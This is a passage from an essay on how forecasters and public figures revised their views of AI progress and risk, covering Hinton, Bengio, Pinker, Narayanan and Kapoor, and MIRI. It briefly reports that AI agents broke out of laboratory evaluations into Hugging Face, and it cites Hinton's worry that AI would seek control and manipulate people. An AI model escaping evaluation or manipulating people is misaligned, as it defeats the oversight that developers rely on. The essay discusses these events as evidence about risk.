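|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
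| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected AI to win olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert had expected it in 2030. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, underestimated it by more.

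Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had also expected faster change in green technology, which made them less accurate there. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a simple formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

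The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, including risk from AI, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But the accuracy score also covers subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture, so there could still be a link between worry about AI and accuracy on AI questions.

In the same 2025 report, the institute announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly. Surveying the same people over time is the most direct way to see whether they revise their views when AI progress surprises them.

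### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the newsletter publisher AI Digest asked the public to forecast AI's progress during the year, and Epoch AI helped score the results. The 421 respondents differed greatly from the superforecasters. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

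The forecasters' median predictions for benchmarks were good. They predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7 percent. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 percent when the result was 80.9, and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test, predicting 62 percent when the result was 82. Their task was easier than that of the tournament's forecasters, because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three and had already seen reasoning models.

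The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

The forecasting error most relevant to catastrophe was about weapons. The median respondent put the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from its models to "high" at 30 percent, and OpenAI did so. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training. Epoch AI mentions another 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biological work. Superforecasters' opinions about lethal technology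 were the second most valuable crux for the skeptics in the 2023 study, so a similar underestimate by superforecasters could delay the update the skeptics promised.

Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

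## Skeptics who changed their minds

Eight weeks of argument hardly moved the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, but other people have changed their views of AI a great deal and explained why in public. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter, who all did so in 2023. Before then, they had mostly doubted that powerful AI would come soon. That is different from thinking it would be safe, though people often count them as converted skeptics.

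### Hinton's joke test

For years Hinton believed that neural networks were inferior to the brain. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he once thought AI might need up to 50 years to outsmart people, but by May 2023 his tentative estimate was 5 to 20. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

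Hinton had come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains, as he discusses in the University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*. Many copies of a model can each study different data and then pool what they learned by combining the changes to their connections, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words. Hinton also noted that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, although it probably had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. That comparison measures knowledge per connection, which favors machines, but people would do better on knowledge per sentence read, since a model reads more than anyone could in a lifetime.

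Hinton also had a test, which was whether AI could explain why a joke was funny. He told Wired that May that he had been saying for years this would take a long time. He called it a kind of litmus test, and Google's language model PaLM had passed it. But it was a test of understanding, and a machine that can explain jokes isn't obviously dangerous.

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind much less about the danger of AI than about when it would arrive. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that he didn't expect AI more intelligent than people before 2070. In 2023 he brought the date forward and described how control might fail. MIT Sloan reports that he worried a system able to set its own subgoals would soon seek more control. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes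 him saying that AI will have learned to manipulate people from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote".

### Bengio and the Turing test

According to O'Brien, Bengio had warned for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. In 2017 he also endorsed the Asilomar principles, which include a call to plan for existential risks from AI. LeCun endorsed them too, so Bengio's endorsement is weak evidence that he was alarmed.

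After ChatGPT came out, Bengio shortened his forecast for human-level AI. He and others had thought it was decades or even centuries away, but in July 2023 he told a Senate committee that it might be only a few years away. He had already signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

In May he told O'Brien that the latest language models passed the Turing test, at least on the surface, and that this milestone could have "drastic consequences". He doesn't seem to have named it as a warning sign beforehand. He was thinking mostly of people using AI for disinformation and cyberattacks, so he was then at least as worried about misuse as about AI escaping control.

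### Hofstadter's old criteria

Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* compares the human self to a mathematical sentence that refers to itself. In a passage that appears in *Douglas Hofstadter*, Scott Alexander recalls the book's prediction that a program able to beat a grandmaster might decide that chess was boring and prefer to write poetry. Deep Blue won at chess but couldn't play checkers. In 1996, after it took its first game from Kasparov, Hofstadter openly dropped chess as a test of thought, telling the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't.

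In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter said he had once thought that human-level AI was hundreds of years away, so "I wasn't worried about it". This resembles an implied condition for concern, though he was describing his earlier view in hindsight. He listed abilities that machines had gained since then, including Go, translation and writing poetry. He now thought AI might surpass people in five years, or twenty, or at some date he couldn't guess.

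Part of his reasoning came from a criterion he had worked out long before. In the 1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences from random words, and wondered why his own words had meaning and the program's didn't. His answer, which he developed in the book, was that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world. By 2023 he thought chatbots' words often did. Chatbots still made mistakes, and he mentioned ChatGPT's "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (when n is 1, the number is 4). But he told Kim that if the words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness. Each of those further steps is open to dispute, but he hadn't devised the criterion to fit ChatGPT.

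He also said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He may have conceded too much. Signals travel one way while a model chooses a word, but that word then becomes part of the input for the next one, forming a kind of loop.

Hofstadter was already afraid of AI before the interview. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, writes in a 2019 book that he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he was terrified. He mainly feared then that creativity and depth would turn out to be easy to mechanize. In 2022 he was still ridiculing GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions. By 2023 he also thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity. He told Kim that being overtaken might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years. He still didn't trust the machines, and The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023)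 quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities.

### Progress, dates and danger

Several of the people who changed their minds in 2025 and 2026 had underestimated AI progress. The *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose wrote in a 2025 column, reprinted in the Oman Observer, that he used to scoff at the idea of AI taking over the world but had come to take AI progress more seriously. Sarah Constantin admits in *Rethinking AI* that she "seriously underrated the AI industry" and had thought, for example, that AI-trained industrial robots would not happen. She still doubts that current models have agency, which she thinks an AI may need to robustly protect itself and gather resources. Others could treat agency as an implied trigger for concern if she said how to test for it.

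In 2015, Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that talk of AI risk was distracting the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money, from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would transform society. He doesn't say he should have accepted any particular estimate of the danger, since the people he had dismissed disagreed about that too.

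Matthews also says he was misled by a rule of thumb that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about the danger and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Computer scientists did so in May 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and many others signed the statement on extinction. He now trusts the people who predicted all this much more. Their record makes that reasonable for forecasts of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe.

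Others changed their minds about when superintelligent AI will arrive. That is the subject of the admission in the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'*, a Defense One article by Croxton (2026), which reports that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the 2024 interview in which Chollet said what would change his mind, made a similar change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030.

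Patel once asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. He says AI now does this in mathematics on a large scale. He expects it to matter even more in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care less about understanding them. He also cites METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI probably accounting for most of the speed-up. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness. An AI could meet his old challenge about discoveries and still have that weakness.

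In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then became less comfortable with that position. He points out that the findings concern the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence later think other things will hold it back, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. People with long timelines also need not be skeptical of the risk. The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation around 2040, but he agrees in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that civilization needs a plan for superintelligence.

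A smaller group changed their minds about the danger itself. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who works for an AI safety organization. The writer was never much of a skeptic, having earlier put the chance of doom at 5 to 15 percent, but had scoffed privately at the idea that an AI would try to escape from a laboratory evaluation. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The writer now thinks people will lose control of AI unless society responds seriously, though they also think society probably will.

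In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), Fernando Borretti writes that he had hoped making AI safe would be a normal engineering problem, partly because early language models seemed so human. He thinks reinforcement learning has since made models more capable and less well-behaved. He had also assumed that people would want to stay in control, but he now expects them to hand it over willingly, because he sees them letting AI write their essays and asking it about major life decisions. Those habits are weak evidence that people would give up political power, and Borretti himself calls the evidence "tiny little grains".

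### People who became less worried

Some people have moved the other way. Richard Smith, who was writing a book about the risk of extinction from AI, explained in March 2026 in SFU's *(Somewhat) More Optimistic* why he had become more hopeful. Looking at how a model produces an answer made it seem to him less like an alien mind and more like a distorted reflection of what people had put into it. He also thought that lawsuits and product standards could slow the enormous spending that superintelligence would require.

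Bengio said in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. He was working on AI that would make predictions without having goals of its own, and hoped it could block dangerous actions by other systems. Policymakers' attention to AI risk had also reassured three participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. In these cases, people became less worried because of how people were responding to AI, rather than because they thought AI had turned out to be weak.

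Good behavior by AI models has also reassured people, though it no longer reassures Borretti. According to Patel, Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. If models stay nice as they become more capable, that would be a good reason to worry less.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes changes of mind in both directions. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky frightened the writer in 2022, more moderate writers later calmed them, and the break-ins frightened them again. An interviewer in 2025 could have presented the writer as someone who had sensibly stopped worrying about AI risk.

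### What set off the changes

None of these people seems to have published a condition for concern, seen AI meet it, and then become worried as promised. Hinton's joke test and Hofstadter's criterion for meaning were about understanding rather than concern. Matthews had a test of whether institutions would react, but he described it only after it had failed. The forum writer had scoffed only in private.

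The three skeptics who changed their minds in 2023 were influenced most by using a language model or seeing what one could do. Later accounts more often cite a trend, an incident or another group's report. Arguments alone were seldom enough. The forum writer, for example, had found Yudkowsky's argument intellectually convincing in 2022 but had done little about it.

The skeptics who did name conditions, such as Etzioni, have changed their views less than Hinton and Bengio. Hinton and Bengio may have been calm mainly because they thought powerful AI was far away, so once they stopped believing that, they had little else to reassure them. Etzioni could still say that AI has no will of its own. If so, how readily skeptics change their minds depends less on whether they named conditions than on how many other reasons they have for not worrying.

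The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many people who revised their forecasts after METR's report should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also worries that some revised too far. A visible event can therefore prompt people to make a revision that the evidence had justified for months, and they then give the event too much credit for it.

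### Why conversion stories mislead

A famous scientist who becomes frightened of his own work makes a better story than one who feels much as he did last year. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 skeptics change their minds and half of the 50 write about it, while only 1 in 50 of the other 950 writes to say that nothing has changed. Readers will then find

25 / (25 + 19) ≈ 57 percent

of the accounts describing a conversion, although 95 percent of skeptics stayed put. The real proportions are unknown, but plenty of people have stayed put. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, told O'Brien in 2023 that talk of AI causing extinction was unproductive. In 2026 Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, still denied that Anthropic and OpenAI could build superintelligence. Partial changes attract less attention too. Dan Williams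 (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, accepts the direction in which proponents think AI is heading, but treats its speed and scale as separate questions.

The date of a statement can also mislead, because people choose when to speak. Hinton waited until he had left Google. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told O'Brien that Hinton should have spoken up while he had power there, especially after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. Opinion also swings. 80,000 Hours describes a wave of forecasts in early 2025 that advanced AI would arrive soon, doubts later that year and alarm in early 2026, while AI steadily became more useful.

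People's reasons are harder to check than their conclusions, because people tend to remember their reasons as neater than they were. Matthews attributes part of his error to a bias against futurism that he isn't sure he could have put into words at the time. He acknowledges that he now works for a foundation that funds AI safety research, which gives him some incentive to think the work is important.

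The economist Noah Smith argued in 2023 that language models wouldn't destroy humanity, and had pointed out in an earlier post that people can imagine catastrophes from almost any technology. In late 2025 he still expected superintelligence to live peacefully with people. After his pet rabbit bit him in February 2026, Smith (2026) wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that a tiger would have killed him and that humanity's future was mostly outside its control.

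When readers asked Smith what had changed his mind, he answered in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, "I was in a worse mood," as his rabbit had been ill. He also thought AI had become scarier since 2023, and in an interview with Liron Shapira he discussed AI agents as one reason. Mood probably affects many people who change their minds, though few mention it.

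## Doubting what AI can do and doubting that it is dangerous

Someone who believes both that powerful AI is far away and that it would be safe can stay fairly calm about the progress that alarmed Hinton and Bengio. Critics tend to call this moving the goalposts. Whether they are right depends on how much of the person's confidence came from each belief.

### Two figures, multiplied

A simple estimate of the risk multiplies the chance that someone builds very capable AI by a certain date by the chance of catastrophe if they do:

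risk = P(capable AI) × P(catastrophe | capable AI).

Suppose a skeptic puts the first figure at 10 percent and the second at 2 percent. Her estimate of the risk is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 percent. Then an AI system passes a test that she had thought was hard. If such a pass is five times likelier when capable AI is near than when it isn't, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability) raises her first figure to

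(5 × 0.1) / (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 36 percent,

and the risk to 0.36 × 0.02, or about 0.7 percent. Her estimate is still low, but it has more than tripled.

She might have a good reason to leave her estimate at 0.2 percent. Perhaps the test was uninformative, because a system was just as likely to pass it whether or not capable AI was near. The likelihood ratio would then be one instead of five, and her estimate would not change, though she would be easier to believe if she had said so before a system passed. Or perhaps the second figure fell at the same time. To keep the estimate at 0.2 percent, it would have to drop from 2 percent to about 0.56 percent, and only news about safety could justify that, such as a reliable new way of controlling AI systems. Fast progress might even raise the second figure, because people would have less time to prepare.

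The second figure also limits the risk to 2 percent, however many tests AI passes. Another pass of the same strength would raise the first figure to 74 percent and the risk to 1.5 percent, and a third would raise the risk to 1.9 percent. (Real tests overlap, so each new pass would count for less.) A skeptic whom AI has surprised several times should therefore put the risk close to her second figure, and the useful argument to have with her is about that figure.

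### Pinker on intelligence and motives

Steven Pinker has doubted both AI's capabilities and its danger. He has argued against the danger since at least 2015, when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accepted that physical calculation can produce reasoning, so he was not claiming that minds contain something machines can never have. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes his main argument, that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker thought AI might just as well develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

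Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a version of the argument that begins, "Even if we did have superhumanly intelligent robots". The words "even if" make the argument independent of how capable AI becomes. In ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says that his case "extends to more powerful systems". He argues that a machine that turned people into paperclips to meet its goal of making paperclips would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and give it power.

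His doubts about capability are separate, and they have held up poorly. In 2022 he doubted that larger models would avoid mistakes like GPT-2's miscounting of trophies. As Alexander points out, he noted in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

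The fullest record of Steven Pinker's reasons is his debate with Scott Aaronson, both sides of which appear in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker began by asking whether critics who kept finding new blunders in new models would "just be moving the goalposts". He thought not, because he saw the blunders as evidence about whether people use language the way GPT-3 does, and scientists need new tests as they learn more about such a question. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become good at language in about three years. But Pinker also wrote that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as airplanes do, so whether people use language the way GPT-3 does reveals little about what AI will be able to do or how dangerous it might be.

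Pinker admitted in the same essay that deep learning had already refuted his intuitions about what large networks could do, but he still rejected the idea of general intelligence. He defined intelligence as using information to reach a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore expected no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

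Aaronson replied with a thought experiment about a computer simulation of Albert Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. If it could work with sped-up simulations of other great minds, people would have little intellectual work left to do. Aaronson wanted an example that anyone would call superintelligent, so that the remaining question was whether engineers could build something that capable. He didn't expect anyone to build AI by simulating brains this way.

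Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's call for a world government. He also argued that speed adds little. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster hardly helps unless the searcher knows where to look, and scientists still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials. Aaronson objected that a simulated Einstein would know where to look as well as the real one did. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, and the AI proofs of 2026 don't refute it, because mathematics doesn't need experiments. The proofs do show that AI can search a huge space of ideas well, which Pinker had given readers little reason to expect.

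In his October 2026 letter, Alexander also argued against Pinker's view that intelligence is a collection of unrelated skills. He pointed out that the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either, and that psychologists have found similar correlations in rats and primates. This is good evidence that progress in one skill tends to bring progress in others, but it isn't evidence about what goals a capable system would have.

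Pinker has twice answered Alexander at length. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in September, Pinker (2026) declined a public debate, saying that such events reward clever put-downs. He repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine. He also said that he valued bets, but that they should be about verifiable predictions, not which speaker an audience prefers.

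Pinker's November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), traces his skepticism to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody of the exchange, quotes Pinker's name for such odds, "moods with decimal points". It also has him cite AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse.

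Four days later, Pinker was a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast. The episode summary, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), lists its main questions as whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where estimates of extinction come from. Pinker had been asking the first since at least 2015 and the second since at least 2022. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reprints a passage from March 2023 in which he also complained that the case for AI risk links "one dubious assumption after another" in a long chain.

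Pinker is consistent in returning to reasons he gave before GPT-4 came out. But one link in the chain he complained about was that AI would become highly capable, and that link is now much less dubious. Even if every other link is as weak as he thinks, his estimate of the risk should have gone up. It is hard to tell whether it has, because he dislikes numerical odds. "Preposterous" is also an estimate of probability, but it could cover both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.

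Pinker also signed a November 2026 statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Pinker's signature doesn't show that he had adopted Alexander's view, since someone can think a company is reckless or hypocritical without expecting its products to end the world.

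### Marcus and the danger of weak AI

Gary Marcus shares many of Pinker's doubts about capability but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. Fortune (2022) interviewed him and the linguist Noam Chomsky three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Impressive text and image generators had revived talk of AGI, and Marcus doubted that such systems would lead to it. The following March, he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote around the same time that his immediate worry was mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that people use widely and connect to everything.

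The formula for risk leaves this worry out, because it counts only catastrophes that very capable AI causes. The full version has a second term:

risk = P(capable) × P(catastrophe | capable) + P(not capable) × P(catastrophe | not capable).

Another person might share the skeptic's estimates of a 10 percent chance that AI becomes very capable and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, but also see a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. Their total is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 percent. After a model passes the test, it rises to about 0.7 + 0.6, or 1.4 percent after rounding. This is an increase of only a quarter, because this person already saw a risk from less capable AI. Someone who thought unreliable AI was more dangerous could even become less worried when a model passed.

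Marcus never offered AI's weakness as a reason to relax, so his failed predictions about capability don't count against his view of risk as they would against a skeptic's. They do weaken his reasons for worrying about unreliable systems. By 2026 he was also worried about AI advancing faster than the work on controlling it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that rapid progress in AI needn't mean great danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change most jobs, but over decades.

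They separate inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to use the products well, and they argue that each step can only go so fast. Electricity hardly affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

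Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They also expect what counts as AGI to keep changing. If AGI means a machine that can do all valuable work, then each task that machines take over becomes cheap, people move to other tasks, and the definition shifts to cover those tasks.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) pointed out that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject their argument about safety. They also wrote in the guide that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks with "we have work to do but we're on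 track".

The guide is unusually clear about what should and shouldn't change people's minds. Many readers warmed to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a mistake, because the theory doesn't predict that AI will stop improving. They added that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against the theory either. They planned a system to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, and said that this would test their claims about other barriers much more severely. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a footnote, they accepted that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

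The footnote is hard to reconcile with the advice to ignore breakthroughs, because a breakthrough could be in automating AI research. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic fourteen months later is still some way short of AI improving itself without people, but it is the kind of evidence that should shift their view.

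They gave no figure for when recursive self-improvement would count as achieved, and there may be no recognizable moment when it happens. In their essay, they expect AI's role in research to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects that too, although it thinks the growth will be very fast. A usable condition would need a measurable quantity, such as how much faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it.

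### The AI Futures Project's reply

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives recursive self-improvement as the project's main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The project expects this process to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI that can get around most of the barriers they describe. It also thinks they study the wrong users, because the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not cautious ones like hospitals. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armies. An AI company, for example, doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its newest model for research.

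The two sides draw very different conclusions from data on doctors. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. These surveys covered different questions and different doctors, so they can't settle how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that nearly a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on a given day.

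The project also disputes the view that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. It cites a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. Whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a human depends on whether one measures length or weight, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is bigger than a human. Likewise, it could be hard to rank people by intelligence but easy to see that a far more capable machine is more intelligent than they are. This reply also works against Pinker's objection, though it doesn't show that such a machine is possible.

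Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. This is convincing for a new drug or a new factory, since even a more capable AI has to wait for clinical trials or construction. It is less convincing for harm that happens entirely inside computers. The guide says that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but the break-ins of summer 2026 happened while developers were still evaluating the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that the damage was limited. Even so, the break-ins are better evidence against their argument about control than any exam result could be.

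### Williams's responsible skeptics

The philosopher Dan Williams has tried to describe a skepticism that is still tenable after the progress of 2026, which he calls responsible AI skepticism. A responsible skeptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities it plainly has, or predict with confidence that deep learning is about to hit a wall. The skeptic also assumes that machines could in principle reproduce any human ability, but still doubts whether AI will soon automate its own development, whether that will quickly produce superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would transform the world within a few years.

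Williams, who is sympathetic to this position, names Pinker and Narayanan as examples. Pinker is a better example in 2026 than he was in February 2023, when he doubted that AI would improve very fast. Someone can come to hold this position just by dropping predictions that failed, so holding it is weak evidence of how accurate their earlier predictions were.

His case for doubt starts from the idea that "crazy things rarely happen", so a forecast of the largest and fastest change in history needs very strong evidence. But he doesn't think any argument for skepticism is decisive. He concludes that responsible skeptics have to allow that the other side might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on what societies decide. In the formula's terms, a 0.7 percent risk of a disaster that could kill everyone is high, so a person can keep that low estimate and still think governments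 should prepare.

Responsible skeptics have already conceded so much about what AI can do that another passed test would do little to weaken their position. It is more useful to check their claims about speed, for instance by measuring how much AI accelerates AI research or how fast the economy grows.

### Which came first?

Publication dates are a rough test of whether a skeptic made up an argument about danger to cover a failed prediction about capability. If the argument was in print before AI did what the skeptic had doubted it could do, the skeptic didn't invent it in response to the failure.

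| Skeptic | Doubt about capability | What challenged it | Reason for expecting little danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Larger models will probably repeat old blunders (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate (2015) |
| Etzioni | Programs can't pass fourth-grade science tests (2014) | Aristo (2019) | AI has no will of its own (2014) |
| LeCun | A text-only model will never learn that objects move with a table (2022) | ChatGPT (2022) | Engineers can give machines safe objectives (2019) |
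| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI is nowhere close to improving itself (September 2025) | METR's report on Anthropic (2026), not conclusive | Risks arise from deployment, which is slow (April 2025) |

All of them pass this test. Someone would fail it if in 2022 they said only that chatbots were autocomplete, and they first mentioned motives after the Riemann proof.

Passing shows that a reason is old, but not that it is good or was ever the main one. Skeptics can fairly object that people often have several independent reasons for a belief and needn't rank them. A homeowner may feel safe from burglars because her door has a strong lock and because she owns nothing worth stealing. If the lock breaks, she can honestly repeat the second reason, but she should also admit that a burglary is now more likely, unless the lock was useless all along.

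A skeptic who gives five reasons but names a test for only one can give up that reason and keep the conclusion, then do the same with the next. Checking the dates of the reasons never reveals this, because the skeptic stated each fallback reason early. The skeptic may be right every time, but outsiders can't tell.

Pinker's reasons could be tested. His claim that a sophisticated society wouldn't empower a badly flawed machine is about how people behave, and some evidence already bears on it. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its developer briefly took it down and then restored it, and the AI Futures Project notes that millions of people kept asking it questions. Pinker needn't give up his claim over this, since an offensive chatbot is very different from a machine in charge of factories. But he could say what kind of misbehavior he expects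 would make people withdraw a system, and what he would conclude if they kept using it. Narayanan and Kapoor could do the same for their claim that control isn't hard, by saying how many escapes from testing would change their minds.

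## Whether AI risk proponents pass the same test

Anyone who asks Steven Pinker what would alarm him should also ask AI risk proponents what would reassure them. Did they name a reassuring result in advance, and did it happen? If so, did they become less worried, cite an older reason for worry, give a new one, dispute the result or say nothing? The longest such argument is about whether AI systems understand human values.

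### Barnett's charge against MIRI

In October 2023, seven months after conceding his bet against fast AI progress, Matthew Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that GPT-4 should make Eliezer Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues at MIRI, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, more optimistic about alignment. His argument depends on separating three problems:

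- understanding: the AI can work out what people value
- specification: people can get a usable judgment from the AI of how good or bad an outcome is
- caring: the AI acts on that judgment

An AI that understands human values could still lie about them. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that MIRI had always treated getting an AI to care about human values as a further problem. But he thought MIRI's researchers had also said that specifying those values was hard, and that GPT-4 was making this look much easier. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant.

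Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had not believed since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made that harder. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he hadn't made.

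### What the older texts say

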